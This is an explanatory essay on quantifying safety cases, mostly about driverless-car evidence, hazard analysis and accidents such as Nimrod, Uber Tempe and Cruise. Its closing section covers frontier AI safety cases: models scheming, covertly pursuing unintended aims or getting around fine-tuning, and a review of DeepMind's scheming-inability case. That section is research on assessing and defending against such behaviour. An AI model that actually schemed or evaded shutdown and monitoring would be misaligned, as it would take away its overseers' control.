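But this is no longer the least favorable prior. The assessor said that the rate was *at most* 10⁻⁹, so it could be far lower. If the assessor was 90% confident that the car was almost perfect, a death is very strong evidence against that belief. The worst case therefore puts the 90% probability at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵, reasoning that even perfect software can't prevent a catastrophic tire failure.

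| Where the 90% sits | Confidence after one death in 100 million miles | Total miles needed to return to 96%, with no second death |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 69% | 340 million |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 20% | 530 million |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0002% | 1.6 billion |

The last row is too pessimistic for a car in ordinary traffic. A rate of 10⁻¹⁵ would mean one death in more than 300 years of all American driving, and no car could achieve that if the count includes deaths caused by other drivers hitting it. If crash records showed that even a perfect car would be involved in at least one death per 10 billion miles, the assessor could use the second row. The company would still need more than 400 million further miles to regain the lost confidence after one death, and anyone who wanted to attribute that death to bad luck would need to have stated beforehand how often to expect such deaths.

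### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has the most useful public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo takes its crash data from federally required reports and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

For comparison, it estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate uses police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

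| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury: vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury: pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury: cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
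| Injury: motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury: one vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The intervals are calculated from the rounded counts and treat the human figures as exact. For example, three serious crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance. Waymo calculates its percentages slightly differently, but the human figures are based on so many miles that chance hardly affects them.

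These reductions are too large to be luck, and they have been stable as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction in injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported 82% after 220 million miles, which is also the current figure. The reductions also hold in each city, though for injury crashes they range from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

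According to Safe Home Alabama (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. IIHS counted the kinds of crashes that people typically report to the police, including some without injuries, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Waymo's 82%.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them as a separate category. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of RAND's requirement of 275 million miles. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. The national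 rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for city streets.

A 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, because similar crashes cause both. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these were all crashes that humans had, so the simulation provides no evidence about deaths in situations that only a driverless car would get into.

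### Whether the human benchmark is fair

In an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports. The comparison with recent cars largely answers an objection in ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*, that the average for human-driven cars includes very old vehicles with no modern safety technology. Waymo collaborated on the study, but claims are still a useful check on crash counts because they also depend on who was liable.

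The average driver's crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. That is a fair answer if the question is whether replacing today's drivers would reduce injuries, but it is less useful in Britain, where the law compares automated vehicles with careful and competent drivers.

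A rough calculation suggests that excluding human crashes involving alcohol, distraction or fatigue would narrow the gap without closing it. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If the same shares apply to serious-injury crashes, with no overlap, and the miles driven are left unchanged, the human figure falls from 58 to 27. Waymo's three crashes would still be 89% fewer.

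Another objection concerns unreported crashes. Waymo raises its figure for human drivers' injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that the police don't hear about. Without this correction, the figure would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that it may not fit every city. Waymo doesn't apply it to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the reductions for those don't depend on it.

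Critics can overstate Waymo's risk by comparing its crashes per mile with human crashes per mile, rather than with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile. An average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so this comparison makes a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous.

Some differences still can't be corrected for well. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, even though crashes are more frequent late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore apply to that kind of driving, and assessing safety on a snowy mountain road would require other evidence.

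These findings also apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Without a company's mileage, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026) answers "We Don't Know". That is right for driverless cars as a class but too cautious for injury crashes in the cities where Waymo now operates.

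### Software updates

Last year's crashes can predict next month's only if the risk per mile stays the same, and a software update can change that risk. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few crashes to compare. Researchers often combine data on other safety technology in the same way, such as automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. The combined data give a good estimate of the fleet's effect on crashes so far, but they don't test a new release well.

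If a faulty release had serious-injury crashes at ten times the human rate, or about two per million miles, a million miles of driving would raise the total from three serious crashes to five. The published reduction would fall only from 95% to 91%. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, so its fleet could cover a million miles in less than two days. Waymo uses a separate safety framework and safety case, rather than this total, to approve each release, and uses the crash data afterward to check that process.

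Zhao and colleagues point out that a falling failure rate doesn't mean every update was an improvement, and that a forecast based on the trend won't reflect a bad update until the next failure. They also warn against relying on the rate at which safety drivers take over from the software. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger, and they may pay less attention as the software gets better. A company could also lower the rate by telling its drivers to intervene less.

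Even a small change can make old evidence irrelevant. *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of a test oracle that engineers checked thoroughly against the previous version of a system, whose requirements have since changed "a little". Unless the engineers know more about how the parts fit together, the old checks have zero weight as evidence, because they didn't cover how the oracle handles the changed requirements.

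### New cities and weather

A company that moves to a new city usually has good reasons to think that its old miles still count for something. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state a confidence φ that the car's death rate in the new city is no higher than in the old one. In their example, the fleet has driven the 69 million clean miles that support 95% confidence in the old city. The extra clean miles needed for the same confidence in the new one are:

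| Confidence that the new city is no worse | Extra miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of only 1% requires 19 million miles. In the last row, the fleet would need more miles than it took to establish the claim in the first city, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the car met its engineering goal there but has made no such statement about the second city. If the evidence for that goal, such as a verified braking system, applies equally in both cities, the assessor should say so, and the fleet will then need fewer miles.

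The same calculation applies to a new software version, where φ is the confidence that it is no worse than the old one. A developer that updates its software every few weeks would have to be almost certain that each update made it no worse to avoid starting a long new test.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply a related method to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are adverse, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then replace about 120 clean summer ones. With 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence rises from 84.4% with no winter record to 89.9% with a thousand clean winter scenarios, and levels off as more winter scenarios are added.

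Discounting the old evidence at eight to one is more sensible than counting it in full or discarding it, but the 90% is still a judgment. It is plausible because summer has fewer adverse scenarios, though that reasoning leaves out hazards that are more common in summer, such as children playing near the road. The method also gives no reason to reuse summer miles for winter, which should worry a company expanding from Phoenix to a city with snow.

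### Repeated miles and simulated ones

The calculations so far treat every mile as an independent test. But the hospital shuttle drives the same loop every day, so its thousandth lap adds much less information than its first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adapts conservative Bayesian inference to test results that may depend on one another. In its analysis of driverless cars, a record with some failures can allow confidence to approach certainty. The result makes sense because a record with no failures could come from either a safe car or one that keeps passing the same easy test.

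The way a company records failures also affects what an assessor can conclude from them. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by braking the car for no reason or by not braking when it should. If the log records only that a failure happened, an assessor doesn't know which kind it was. They show that even an attempt to use such data cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

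Even a better log can't always show whether the monitor needed to brake. When it brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. To judge which, someone has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, including how other people would have reacted, and the result depends on the simulator.

Simulation can supply far more miles than road testing. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven 20 million on the road. Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but say that the main doubt then becomes whether the test setup and the test oracle can be trusted.

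More simulated miles can't remove that doubt. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that its simulator can't reproduce the fault that would make the shuttle unsafe. An unsafe shuttle would then have at least a 10% chance of a clean result, however long the simulation ran. A safe shuttle's chance can't exceed 100%, so a clean result can multiply the odds that the shuttle is safe by at most 10. A team that starts out 50% confident that the shuttle is safe can therefore reach at most 91% confidence.

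To get further, the team has to improve the simulator or compare its predictions with what happens on the campus. That comparison works better for measurements of common events, such as how far the shuttle travels before it stops for a pedestrian, than for rare events, such as a coat getting caught in the doors.

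## What accidents show about incomplete hazard analysis

A safety case can miss a danger, such as a coat caught in the shuttle's doors, however good its proofs, trials and calculations are. Engineers look for such dangers through hazard analysis, the systematic search for states of a system that could lead to harm.

A formal proof also depends on the search for hazards. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, verified five versions of a controller that must slow a car to a given speed by a given point. They started from the goal that the car should keep a safe distance from objects in front and so never hit them, which they offered as a plausible example without a detailed hazard analysis. Working on the proofs exposed dangerous edge cases and unstated assumptions, so formal methods can improve the analysis of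 a hazard that has already been identified. But the goal covers only what is in front of the car, so a car could meet it while driving away with a person trapped underneath.

A team can prove that a list is complete only by checking it against a full set of possibilities. For a panel of ten switches, that set is the 1,024 combinations of switch positions, but no such set exists for a street. The team can model the street and check every state of the model, but Correa-Jullian and colleagues write that the model will never fully represent operation in the real world. Gaps are also common in practice. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military's manual on safety cases, reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive has found real safety cases in which major hazards are not identified "and are therefore never studied".

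### How engineers search for hazards

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works backward through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that can each produce the event alone. One way for the shuttle to drag a passenger is for a coat to get caught in the doors and for the door sensor to miss it. If a coat gets caught at one stop in 10,000, and the sensor misses one caught coat in 100, the tree gives

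1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million stops

The multiplication uses the same sensor miss rate for everything the doors catch. If the doors mostly catch thin belts, and the sensor misses half of those, the true figure is nearer one in 20,000. Fault trees are good at revealing combinations of failures that lead to an event, but analysts have to identify that event before they can draw the tree.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, starts from commands instead of failures. The analysts draw a diagram of what controls what, then ask how each command could cause harm. For the shuttle's command to drive away from a stop, the four standard questions might produce these answers:

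| How the command could cause harm | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | The shuttle stays in front of the ambulance entrance |
| The controller gives it when it is unsafe | A passenger's coat is in the doors |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shuttle moves before a wheelchair user has fastened the strap |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The shuttle stops halfway across a junction |

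All of these can happen without any part breaking, so STPA is useful for software that does exactly what its designers wrote. But the questions are only prompts, and someone still has to think of the coat. STPA also doesn't provide probabilities.

Zonal hazard analysis examines a machine one area at a time to see which parts are next to each other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* explains that a system that is low-risk by itself can still create a hazard beside another system, and gives a fuel tank as an example. AAPWG, a British working group on aging aircraft, notes that many military aircraft entered service before this technique was established, and that later modifications may have invalidated earlier analyses.

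Famous accidents are a poor test of these methods, because anyone who knows what happened can make any of the methods seem to have predicted it. Trials of language models have the same problem. A model can draft a fault tree or an STPA table in minutes, but if it lists "person trapped under the vehicle" for a driverless taxi, it may have learned that from reports of the Cruise crash described below. A fairer trial would use a system whose accidents happened after the model's training ended, and would count the hazards that people and models each missed. Counting the hazards each lists is easier, but it rewards long lists, in which an important hazard can be overlooked.

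### The Nimrod's paperwork

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refueling, run back along the fuselage into a bay and ignited on a hot-air pipe. *MASSC Issue 3* says it is at least as likely as not that nothing on the aircraft had failed. The valve let out excess fuel and the pipe carried hot air, as designed.

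The aircraft had a safety case, completed by 2005, but parts of it described a safer aircraft than the one the crews flew.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system detected and suppressed fires in the area | The area had no such system |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
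| A fuel coupling leaked once in a million flying hours | By 2006, the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

The safety case also missed the danger of having the valve just ahead of the bay, although fuel had come out of the valve during earlier refueling flights.

The pipe was on the hazard list as Hazard H73. According to the inquiry's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", with H73 in both groups. The defense ministry's project team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the parties signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session.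 The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

Anyone who compared the estimated leak rate with the maintenance records could have seen that the estimate was wrong. One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. At the estimated rate of one leak per million flying hours, 26 leaks would take 26 million flying hours, or almost 3,000 aircraft flying nonstop for a year. Even if the estimate was for each coupling, and each aircraft had 100 of them, about 30 aircraft would have had to fly nonstop all year.

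A confidence calculation would have been less useful for H73. Before the project team classified the hazard, anyone could see without a formula that it was still open. Once the team had classified it as "Tolerable", an assessor who trusted that rating would have entered a high confidence, and any of the rules for combining confidence would have carried the mistake into the claims above it. Army Technology reported that the project team's leader told the inquest the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

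The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because many of the flights came before the aircraft was regularly exposed to this hazard. The permanent refueling equipment dated from about 1989, and the fleet's workload rose in the late 1990s.

The inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. That looks easier in hindsight than it was, because before the fire H73 was one open entry among many. The inquiry also had to infer the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared, and an earlier board of inquiry thought a leaking coupling equally likely. But the strongest criticism relies on evidence that existed before the fire, namely the records of leaks and overflows and the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004.

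Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He wanted the armed forces to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them called "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. He endorsed a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about diagrams that claim "all identified hazards" are acceptably mitigated and refer the reader to a hazard log. The word "identified" creates a bad incentive, because the claim is easier to support when a team identifies fewer hazards.

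### Uber's test car in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it switched, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

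The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 23 m from her. Uber had limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 40 m to stop. Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking, to guard against false alarms. If maximum braking couldn't prevent a crash, the software didn't use it to make the crash less severe. The car's operator was supposed to take over, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

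Uber's software was not designed to allow for jaywalking pedestrians, although the company knew about the hazard. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered the danger. Uber relied on the operator to respond to jaywalkers, but it had cut the crew from two people to one and disabled Volvo's automatic braking. It also rarely checked the camera recordings that could show whether operators were paying attention. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

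Counting how often people crossed that road away from a crosswalk would have been more useful than a proof or the driving record, because it would have shown designers that the hazard was ordinary. Proving that the braking controller met its specification wouldn't have helped, because the specification contributed to the accident. The driving record wouldn't have helped much, because 50,000 trips without a death support only the claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that fewer than one trip in about 17,000 is fatal.

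Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported. This is little evidence that the software would prevent the next crash, because the engineers knew exactly which case the revision had to handle. Volvo's simulations suggested that its disabled system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. That is better evidence, because Volvo had designed the system before the crash.

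### Cruise's safety maneuver

On October 2, 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) traces the dragging to a pullover maneuver that Cruise had designed to bring the car to a low-risk stop, and to the car's failure to detect the pedestrian underneath. According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had also misjudged which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. Cruise recalled the software, which was running on 950 vehicles. In its recall notice, quoted by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise admitted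 that the car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground.

Applying STPA's second question, when a command would be unsafe, to pulling over leads directly to this hazard. That is easy to see now, but an analyst working through dozens of commands in 2022 might have thought only of passing traffic and blocked driveways.

Cruise estimated after the crash that, without the update, a similar, potentially serious crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fortune (2023). At that rate, testers would have had to drive 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the estimate amounts to between one and ten crashes over that distance, so a company that compared only overall injury rates could have accepted a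 car that drives off with a person underneath.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that the dragging would not have happened if the car had waited for a remote worker's confirmation before it moved. A simple rule requiring this would have helped more than a better estimate. Such a rule protects against hazards that nobody has listed, because the car only has to recognize that it may have hit someone. A stationary car can block an ambulance, but developers can weigh such drawbacks openly in a safety case.

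Accounts of the first impact differ. Exponent concluded that the taxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that the taxi had several ways to avoid hitting the pedestrian, but that its software couldn't recognize that a car in the next lane was about to hit her. A better-designed taxi might well have slowed down earlier. Hindsight affects that judgment more than it affects the criticism of the dragging, because a designer in 2022 would have had to pick this rare sequence out of many.

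### Waymo and school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 driverless taxis because the taxis could pass a stopped school bus while its red lights were flashing. By then, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, none of which had injured anyone. Some happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them.

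This hazard was well known, since American traffic law requires drivers to stop for school buses, but there wasn't enough evidence that the cars would stop in all the positions in which a bus, its lights and its stop sign can appear. Waymo's injury statistics couldn't have revealed the problem because it had caused no injuries. A better calculation would have needed the number of stopped buses the cars met as well as the number they passed, because 19 failures in 50 encounters is a far higher failure rate than 19 in 50,000.

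Hindsight has less influence here because no child died. The difficulty is judging how close the cars came to hurting one.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

An operator can learn something about what its list leaves out from how often new things keep turning up. Suppose the hospital shuttle's operator records 10,000 unusual events and sorts them into types, and 40 of those types have occurred exactly once. A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next event will be of a type that is not yet in the log:

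40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

This is because 40 of the 10,000 events in the log were the only ones of their type. Each of those 40, or 0.4% of the log, would have been new to someone who had seen the other 9,999 events.

The same result follows algebraically. If the events are independent and type i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of types seen exactly once in n events is the sum of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of the types unseen after n − 1 events.

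The estimate measures how common unseen events are, not how harmful they are. If the shuttle has an unusual event every 100 miles, a hazard that arises once in 10 million miles accounts for one event in 100,000. An unseen share of 0.4% could consist of 400 hazards that rare, any of which could be fatal. Even a log in which every type has occurred at least twice is weak evidence that no types are missing, because a type with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 events.

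The result also depends on how the operator sorts events. "Person crossing between junctions" might appear 50 times, while "person pushing a bicycle between junctions at night" appears once. Broad types give a low estimate, so an operator could lower it by merging types, without learning anything more about the campus. Uber's operators already knew about people crossing in the wrong place, so with broad types this method would have counted the Tempe crash as a familiar event.

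Like a crash record, the log predicts poorly once the conditions or the software change, so a summer log underestimates how much will be new in the first snow. The events also may not be independent, for example if 30 of the 40 events seen only once came from the same storm. The log also can't count events that were never recorded. The Cruise taxi didn't detect the woman it was dragging, so a log that relied on the taxi's own detections could have omitted the dragging.

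### Revising the case in service

No list of hazards is certain to be complete, so the operator has to keep looking for signs that some are missing. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, a company that helps developers write such cases. The indicators are measurements that can show a claim may be false, unlike the evidence supporting the claim, which is usually gathered before an assessment. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, near misses and traffic violations, measure harm or something close to it. Leading indicators, such as sensor faults and missed detections, can give earlier warning.

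The Good-Turing estimate can provide an indicator for the claim that the hazard list is complete. If the unseen share is 0.4%, about four of the shuttle's next 1,000 unusual events should be of new types. Ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the operator could treat that many as a sign that the campus has changed or that the list is less complete than estimated.

Under Wagner and Carlan's scheme, a violated claim should trigger a response, which may include grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause and change the system or the argument. They want the safety case linked to the latest test results and fleet data, so that software can show which claims a change affects. Lagging indicators provide little information at first, because a small fleet produces few data. They would therefore allow deployment based on careful engineering, testing, a good safety culture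 and a commitment to monitoring, although the public still bears some risk while the data come in. They reject the argument that a company can set low initial standards because later updates will fix the bugs.

Monitoring works only if the information reaches someone who can act on it. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Cruise's remote assistance workers seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledges that this was partly because the state said the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting that day.

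Teams have to preserve the record of hazards through these revisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* tells them to keep the log for the system's whole life, review it regularly, and close entries that no longer apply instead of deleting them. People also need access to the record. The full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

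Suppose the shuttle's log shows that its doors closed on a dog's leash, with the owner inside and the dog on the pavement, and that a bystander pressed the emergency button in time. Nobody was hurt, so the injury statistics didn't change. But the hazard list didn't include trapped leashes, so the claim that it was complete was false. The team now has to add this hazard, reopen every claim that relied on the old list, and decide whether the shuttle can keep running in the meantime.

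## Attempts to quantify safety cases for advanced AI systems

A safety case for a general-purpose AI model has to allow for people who deliberately look for ways to misuse it, and for the possibility that the model works toward aims its developers never intended. Attackers search for a model's weaknesses, whereas passengers on an autonomous shuttle find its weaknesses by chance, such as when a coat confuses the door sensor. If developers test a hundred methods of attack and miss one, a capable attacker may find that method and use only that.

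An AI model has no restricted setting like the campus loop either, since the same model may help a pupil with homework and run unattended on a company's servers. Developers also have little failure history to learn from. Waymo can count crashes over 271 million miles, but there is no series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and developers often replace a model within months.

### Arguing that a model can't do serious harm

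A developer can avoid some questions about intent by arguing that its model cannot cause serious harm, whoever uses it. Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and four colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to try to quantify confidence in the template's argument.

The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It has two subclaims. The first is that the model, even without its safeguards, would not give attackers extra help with conventional attacks. The second is that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Developers can test the first by giving the model hacking tasks and comparing its scores with an apprentice's, but they can't test for a kind of attack that nobody has seen.

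For novel attacks, the team instead sketched an argument that the damage would be limited. Its premises are that the company would detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that no past novel attack had cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. Both premises are hypothetical. Even if true, the $1 billion figure is weak support, because it covers attacks people made without such a model and excludes damage done before detection.

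Some of the inputs to such a case are forecasts, such as whether executives would take a profitable model offline within a day. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The team had no human experts, so it used a language model in a version of this method. It ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 professional roles such as economist and policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies that changed their answers less.

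The team first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's users, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is encouraging, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, for example by giving every event the average rate.

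The panel then estimated how likely each of eight doubts about the cyber argument was to hold:

| Doubt | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks may grow faster than monitoring can follow | 71% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% |
| Aggregated scores may miss real abilities | 68% |
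| Developers have a limited view of how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Attackers' own datasets may undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| The model may scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% |

If any one of these doubts is correct, the top claim is unsupported. The probability that all of them are wrong is at most 27%, and would be about 1 in 3,700 if they were independent. The team expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of them.

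Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, so the method is fairly repeatable. However, 50 copies of one model may share the same errors. Seven of the eight estimates also lie within 11 points of one another, so they do little to help a developer decide which doubt to investigate first. Today's much stronger models might produce more distinct estimates, and the team expected the approach to become more useful as models improved.

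### The incident-response step

For the seven-day claim, the team multiplied confidence in each subclaim's evidence by confidence in a sideclaim, such as the claim that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Sideclaim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 48% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |
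| The company takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false | 0.8 | 0.7 | 56% |

The team chose these inputs for illustration and didn't get them from the panel. The doubts in the three subclaims are 52%, 19% and 44%, which add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero. The product gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218

or 21.8%. The step also has its own sideclaim, that no delays occur between the three stages. At the 80% confidence the team assumed for it, the result falls to 17.4%.

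The team treated the product as an approximation because the same staff and budget might affect all three stages. When Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example, they found that the product is exact here. Each stage builds on the one before, so the correct calculation is

P(detection) × P(revision, given detection) × P(shutdown, given both)

The subclaims are already conditional. For example, staff have five days to revise the case after an attack is detected, so the 81% is confidence that they will meet that deadline once they know about the attack. Shared staff don't invalidate the calculation, as long as the assessors had those conditions in mind when they chose their numbers.

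However, the 21.8% is exact only for the claim that the company meets all three deadlines, whereas the parent claim is that the whole response takes no more than seven days. If detection took two days, revision three and shutdown one, the company would miss the first deadline but still finish in six days. The 21.8% is therefore a lower limit on confidence in the parent claim, ignoring delays between stages. A company could estimate the total time directly by running drills, although it would struggle to simulate a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

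The calculation has seven inputs, three for evidence and four for sideclaims. If all seven were equal, each would have to be about 99.3% to give 95% confidence in the result, whether the team multiplied them or added their doubts. An assessor who is 99.3% sure that executives would follow the shutdown protocol expects to be wrong in fewer than one in 140 such judgments. The team thought this level would be extremely difficult to reach, and the step is only a small part of a much larger case.

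The paper concluded that confidence in a complete case could easily fall to zero under these two rules. It suggested a more realistic aim, which was for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks. It also found that no choice of rule makes it possible to estimate the damage from an undetected attack whose mechanism is unknown, although Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for any remaining doubt. The shuttle's hazard list was also incomplete, but here attackers are trying to find what is missing.

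### What a failed test shows about ability

Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims that its developers don't intend. In its view, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause such harm. DeepMind tested the model on tasks meant to reveal each ability and concluded that it lacked at least one.

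*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of this argument by Barrett, Bloomfield and four others, which took about four person-months. The reviewers weighed the test results using confirmation theory, the approach behind Good's measure. The results moderately confirmed that the model didn't reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked them in actual use.

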